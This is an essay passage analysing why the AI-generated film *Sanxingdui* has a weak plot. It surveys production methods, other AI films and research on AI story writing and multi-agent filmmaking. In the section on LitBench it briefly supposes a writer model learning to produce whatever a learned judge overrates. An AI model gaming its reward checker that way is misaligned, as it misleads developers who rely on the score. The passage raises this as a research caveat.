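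Other evidence fits this account. 罗 reported that Bona's writers never found a plot for the live-action version, and that the team later rewrote a scene because the model couldn't generate a hug. Some of the story is older than the feature, though. *纯AI制作！2024科幻短剧《三星堆:未来启示录》预告，重现古蜀国青铜盛世* (乌鸦预告片, 2024) includes the trailer for the earlier short drama and a plot summary, in which the leads are already Jiang Cheng and his partner, the scientist Wu Xingyan, who are looking for a code in the bronzes that can save civilisation. Xi Ling, Superbrain and Egypt don't appear in the summary. If the team did work backwards from pictures, it most likely did so when adding these.

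When filmmakers write a story to connect pictures they have already made, those pictures may not show the effects of earlier events. Suppose they have three pictures they love: a woman at a kitchen table, an avalanche, and the same woman at the entrance to a ruined temple. A writer can easily give each one a reason to be in the film. The woman's brother has disappeared in the mountains, she goes to look for him, and the avalanche uncovers the temple where he is trapped. But the team made the temple picture before the story had an avalanche in it, so her cardigan is dry and she isn't limping. To show the avalanche's effects on her, they would have to make that picture again.

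*Sanxingdui* has a similar avalanche. 孔 complains that the characters come out of it almost unhurt, with their hair and clothes unchanged, and blames models that don't carry a character's condition over from clip to clip. The order of work would produce the same clean clothes, so this scene fits both explanations. But when the bronze symbols don't return at the decoding scene, the likelier reason is that nobody planned for them to, because even a model that can't keep faces consistent could show a motionless pattern twice from a reference picture.

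Trey Parker and Matt Stone, who created the cartoon *South Park*, give writers a test for whether scenes connect. If only "and then" fits between two scenes, the story has a problem, and the writer should look for a connection that allows "therefore" or "but". A plot made to fit existing pictures can pass this test on paper. For example, Cancong goes to Egypt because Xi Ling's ship has lost a part there. The audience may still feel an "and then" if the film never made them care about the part.

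The People's Daily treats starting with images as plainly wrong for a long film. 文汇网 calls it a freedom, since the makers can try out whole worlds before committing to a plot, as long as they connect the pictures to people and events afterwards. The makers wanted to compare the people of Shu, who sacrifice to a divine bird, with people of the future, who ask Superbrain what will happen. The 文汇网 review suggests they could have shown the same upturned faces in front of both the bird and Superbrain. The comparison was in the script, but the film explained it instead of giving viewers two pictures to compare.

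文汇网 probably has the better argument here, because good films have begun with pictures. George Miller and a group of artists planned *Mad Max: Fury Road* in about 3,500 storyboard panels before it had a conventional screenplay. A storyboard shows the planned shots in order, so Miller's panels formed a sequence from the start. Starting with pictures is safe enough if they have that kind of order, which a pile of attractive images lacks.

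### When filmmakers find out that a story doesn't work

Most productions do the cheap stages first, which lets people find mistakes while they are still easy to correct. A writer can move a scene in a script in a minute, but a director who wants to move it after the shoot may need the same actors, set and weather again.

| Stage | What the makers can discover | Cost of a change in live action | Cost of a change with generated shots |
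|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Whether events cause one another | A writer's time | A writer's time |
| Storyboard | Whether the pictures make sense in order | An artist's time | Low, and the drawings can guide the model |
| Rough cut, a first full edit | Missing links, rushed or slow scenes | New shooting, unless there is spare footage | New clips, plus time to match them |
| Test screening | What strangers misunderstand or don't care about | New shooting, late in the schedule | New clips, until the final copy goes to cinemas |
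| Reshoot | Whether the repair works | Cast, crew and sets again | More clips |

Animation studios rely on the early stages even more, because finished animation is expensive. Pixar edits its storyboards into a rough film with temporary voices, called a story reel, and shows it to people before animating most of the scenes. In November 1993, Disney executives watched the reels for *Toy Story* and found the cowboy Woody so unpleasant, even in drawings, that they stopped production until Pixar had rewritten the script.

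Generated video makes this kind of test easier. A team could produce a rough version of the whole film in a few days, show it to thirty strangers and ask them what the symbols on the bronzes were for. If nobody knew, the fix would be cheap. At xAI's price of $0.08 a second, a hundred attempts at a three-second shot of the symbols would cost $24. Bona used other models and would also have had to edit the decoding scene around the new shot, so the real cost would be higher, but still far less than bringing back a film crew.

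Bona checked the film repeatedly. Jiang told 七七 that the company always reviews its work on a cinema screen, even work meant for phones, because enlarging the picture reveals unexpected problems. His examples were dropped frames, sound out of sync with the picture and small continuity mistakes, all of which a person can find without following the story.

The short drama's success couldn't show whether the third quarter of an unwritten feature would make sense. Quji told 七七 that three-minute episodes need speed and a small hook at the end, while a cinema film needs a complete structure. The People's Daily complained that Bona brought the logic of short drama into the cinema. The producer had recognised that problem but, if the critics are right, failed to avoid it.

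### Twelve thousand images a minute

Bona's figure of 1.2 million base images gives some idea of how much choosing the makers did. Over 100 minutes, it comes to 200 images for every second of film, or about eight for every frame at the usual 24 frames a second. That would average 800 images per shot if shots last four seconds on average, or 400 if they last two.

The film itself may have used fewer than 1.2 million images. 荔枝新闻 says the team accumulated that total in going from the short drama to the feature. If the count includes the short drama's 39 to 52 minutes, the average falls to between 7,900 and 8,600 images a minute. Many of the images must also be costume designs or portraits for training the character models.

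Either figure is far higher than the storyboards for *Fury Road*, which had about 29 panels a minute. But 1.2 million images over 500 working days is 2,400 a day, or only 24 for each of 100 people. Anyone can look at 24 pictures in a day and pick the best, but it is much harder to remember how one of them relates to a scene that a colleague changed last month.

If the film has 40 scenes, there are 780 pairs of scenes, and the later scene in any pair might depend on the earlier one. Most pairs are unrelated, but someone has to know which scenes are connected. The frame-by-frame checks that Bona describes only cover faults inside a picture or between neighbouring shots. They would not catch the mistake if a bronze symbol appeared in scene 8 and should have returned in scene 35 but didn't.

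The number of images is therefore weak evidence of care over the story. It shows that people rejected many pictures, which they could have done with a brilliant plot or with no plot at all.

### Models that improved faster than the film

The speed at which AI models change gives the makers a better excuse than most. Quji told 七七 that five competing models might come out in a single month, while a cinema film has to pass content and technical reviews and then wait for a release date. According to 浙江宣传, every long AI production must either keep its old shots and look out of date on release, or change models halfway and lose a consistent look. Bona seems to have ended up with both problems. 新周刊 noticed the film's uneven style, as well as older scenes with an oily, over-sharpened appearance that viewers had learned to recognise.

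A rough calculation shows why the team couldn't catch up. If it replaced 20 shots a day, all 2,000 would take 100 working days, or nearly five months. At five new models a month, about 23 more would come out in that time.

This problem explains the film's uneven look much better than it explains the plot. If a team remakes the shot of the woman crossing the hall with a newer model, the picture is sharper but the story is the same. Newer models may allow scenes that older ones didn't, such as the hug, but a team has to reopen the script to use them. The People's Daily complains that revision couldn't keep pace with the technology. But a new version of Seedance doesn't make a script out of date, so a team with a finished script could at least have stopped revising it.

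During the weeks spent replacing old shots, directors and editors were looking at the visuals rather than the story. If part of the plot came from the images, replacing them may also have weakened links that the writers had built around the originals. Bona may have less of this trouble next time. Quji says that the early difficulties have disappeared on the company's second AI feature, *Unplanned: Operation Guanghan*, and that the team now works quite differently.

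### Scripts first, and AI for some of the shots

Other AI films began with a script. 王烨 (2026), in *首部AIGC故事片《奇谭》，究竟是怎么做出来的？*, interviewed the makers of *Qitan*, the 68-minute fantasy that iQiyi released in July. Its AI director, Liu Haiyang, said the film started conventionally, with people discussing and writing the script while the AI team began preparing characters and settings. The team also used AI to collect descriptions of monsters from old murals and books before it generated any pictures. The pictures and script could therefore influence each other, as they did at Bona, but scriptwriting was a separate stage.

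The French filmmaker Kévin Mendiboure also began *Catacombs* with a script, pre-production and prop-making, according to Creative Bloq's *How a filmmaker turned a 10-year-old unmakeable movie idea into reality*. He had the idea ten years earlier, long before any video model could film it. These two productions show that AI filmmakers can choose to start with a script. They don't show that doing so produces better stories, which would require comparing films that differ in little else.

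Many productions use AI for only part of a film. *Behind “ANCESTRA”* (Mathewson, 2025), published by Google DeepMind, describes a short film by Eliza McNitt that combines live action with shots from Veo. More than 200 people worked on it, at least twice as many as on *Sanxingdui*. McNitt based the story of a mother whose child is born with a hole in its heart on her own birth. She knew what the film was about before she had a model to make it with, and actors could play the scenes that depend on facial expressions to convey emotion.

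Netflix uses AI on a much larger scale, and its figure of nearly 300 titles covers uses from planning to post-production. In an early example, the Argentine series *El Eternauta* (2025), AI generated the collapse of a building in Buenos Aires. Netflix said the sequence took a tenth of the time that conventional effects would have. Writers had already decided why the building falls and who is nearby, so the plot would have been the same with conventional effects, which would have cost more.

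Using AI for only part of a film is less risky for a studio. 石 says some film companies are trying it for scene previews, visual effects and post-production, and Jiang also expects it to help live-action films with expensive large scenes. Such films are of little use for judging AI as a storyteller because people do nearly all the storytelling.

### Could a language model have written it better?

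A 浙江宣传 commentary argues that AI can only recombine what is already known, and so tends towards average taste, while a person can draw on experience to connect two unrelated things. This doesn't fit well with its complaint about *Sanxingdui*, where people made the decisions and joined Shu to Egypt without much reason, which shows that people can produce a mechanical collage too. Researchers have tested parts of the general claim about AI.

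*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested how well trained writers and three leading AI models could imitate award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. The 159 judges, who included expert writers and ordinary readers, compared pairs of passages without knowing which was which. When the models worked from ordinary prompts, the experts strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio for quality of 0.13 (1 would mean no preference, and lower values favour the human writing). After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on individual authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI writing, with an odds ratio of 1.87.

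So the same judges could reach opposite verdicts on "AI writing" depending on what someone had done with the model. This is good evidence that people's choices matter and that a model can write prose experts admire. It is only weak evidence about plots, because a 450-word passage can be excellent without setting up anything that must return an hour later. A feature script runs to perhaps 20,000 words, more than 40 times as long.

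Whole long works are harder to compare because somebody has to read them. *WebNovelBench* (2025) uses a language model as the judge, which allows a much larger test than a panel of readers could manage. It gives models the synopsis of a Chinese web novel, asks them to write the story, and ranks the results on eight qualities against more than 4,000 novels by people. But the judge may give higher scores to writing that resembles its own. The synopsis also supplies much of the plot, which is where *Sanxingdui* had the most trouble.

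AI has fared worse in research on plot. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared human and AI stories on the rise and fall of the characters' fortunes, the turning points and the emotional tension. The AI stories were uniformly positive and lacked tension, and their turning points came at less effective moments. Telling the models explicitly about these features improved suspense, diversity and emotional intensity by over 40 per cent. A writer who understands how turning points work could therefore get a noticeably better plot from the same program.

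*Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the same plot developments came back when a model continued a story many times from the same point. Plot elements from AI-written stories kept recurring in the continuations, while those from human stories rarely did. One example is a very short story by Kafka, in which a lost man asks a policeman the way and the policeman tells him to give it up. When asked repeatedly for its own ending, GPT-4 kept writing that the policeman gave helpful directions, often down the same street.

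Someone who buys one ticket doesn't see the other 99 versions, so sameness doesn't necessarily spoil a single film. It matters more to a platform that releases tens of thousands of micro-dramas a month. Human writers working on a deadline also repeat each other. People chose the plot of *Sanxingdui*, and its outline was still conventional.

There is even less evidence about screenplays. In *The Last Screenwriter* (2024), a Swiss feature by Peter Luisi, ChatGPT received the writing credit and human actors played the parts, the reverse of *Sanxingdui*. A London cinema cancelled the premiere after complaints about the idea, so the best-known audience reaction came from people who hadn't seen the film. A proper experiment would be expensive because it would require filming an AI script and a human script with the same cast and budget, without revealing who wrote each one.

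These results suggest that simply asking a model for a script would have been a poor plan, but that asking it for twenty possible reasons to go to Egypt, then choosing among them, might have been useful. Most of the results come from models of 2024 and 2025, and the best models at the end of 2026 are considerably stronger, so they don't set a limit on what a current model could do with the legend of Shu.

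### A film crew of AI agents

Some researchers have tried to automate the crew as well as the writer. *FilmAgent* (2025) gives copies of a language model, called agents, different jobs, including director, screenwriter, actor and cinematographer. Starting from a short idea, the agents develop an outline, write the dialogue and actions for each scene, and then choose the camera positions. At each stage they criticise and revise one another's work. The actor agents, for instance, can object to a line that doesn't suit their character. A program then plays out the result with animated figures in ready-made 3D sets.

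People rated videos made from 15 ideas, and the system averaged 3.98 out of 5, higher than the simpler systems it was compared with. Its agents used GPT-4o and still did better than a single agent using o1, a stronger model. Dividing the work and having it checked therefore helped more than using a better model.

*FilmAgent* also starts with the script and then makes the images, the opposite of what the makers of *Sanxingdui* reportedly did. It uses 3D figures, whose faces stay the same from every angle, so it avoids most continuity problems. This also means its films aren't AI-generated in the way *Sanxingdui* was, with a video model producing the images. The films are short, and scoring well against other automatic systems doesn't show that audiences would pay to see them. If the screenwriter, director and critic agents are all copies of one model, they may also share the same preferences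 and all approve of a stock character like the helpful policeman.

### Why stories are harder to train for than code or proofs

Developers have improved AI at programming and mathematics partly through training in which a model tries a problem many times and a program checks each answer. The training makes the successful kind of answer more likely. The program can run tests on code or verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. No person has to read the answers, and a wrong one can't pass just by being appealing.

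Stories can't be checked by automated tests the way programs can. Suppose a developer wants to learn from 10,000 attempts at writing a program. If each test takes ten seconds, 100 computers can check them all in about 17 minutes. Reading 10,000 feature scripts at two hours each would take one person 20,000 hours, or about ten working years. Readers disagree, so the developer would want several for each script. A low mark also doesn't show which scene caused it, since a reader may lose interest on page 60 because of something missing on page 12.

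*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Storytelling is mostly open-ended, so this gap would explain how the same models can be so good at programming and still bring the policeman back to the same street.

Developers can train a second model to imitate readers' preferences and use it as the checker. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit, where users' votes showed which one people preferred. The best model tested without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the readers on 73 per cent of pairs, and models trained for the task reached 78 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Training a writer model against such a judge would magnify the judge's errors,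 because the writer model learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. Reddit users may also favour a quick twist over slow preparation when they vote.

*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) uses existing books to train a model to plan stories. The model reads a summary of a novel so far and plans the next chapter. It is rewarded if the plan helps another language model predict the chapter the author actually wrote. The reward is calculated automatically, and the training material is long stories with consequences that build up. Human judges compared chapters written from different plans and preferred those from the trained planner on almost every measure, especially in science fiction and fantasy. However, the method gives no extra reward to a plan that leads to a better chapter than the author's.

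Some parts of a plot are nearly as easy to check as code. A program can list every name, object and promise in a script, note where each first appears, and report the ones that never matter again. But the writers of *Sanxingdui* couldn't have used it to work out how long Cancong should hesitate.
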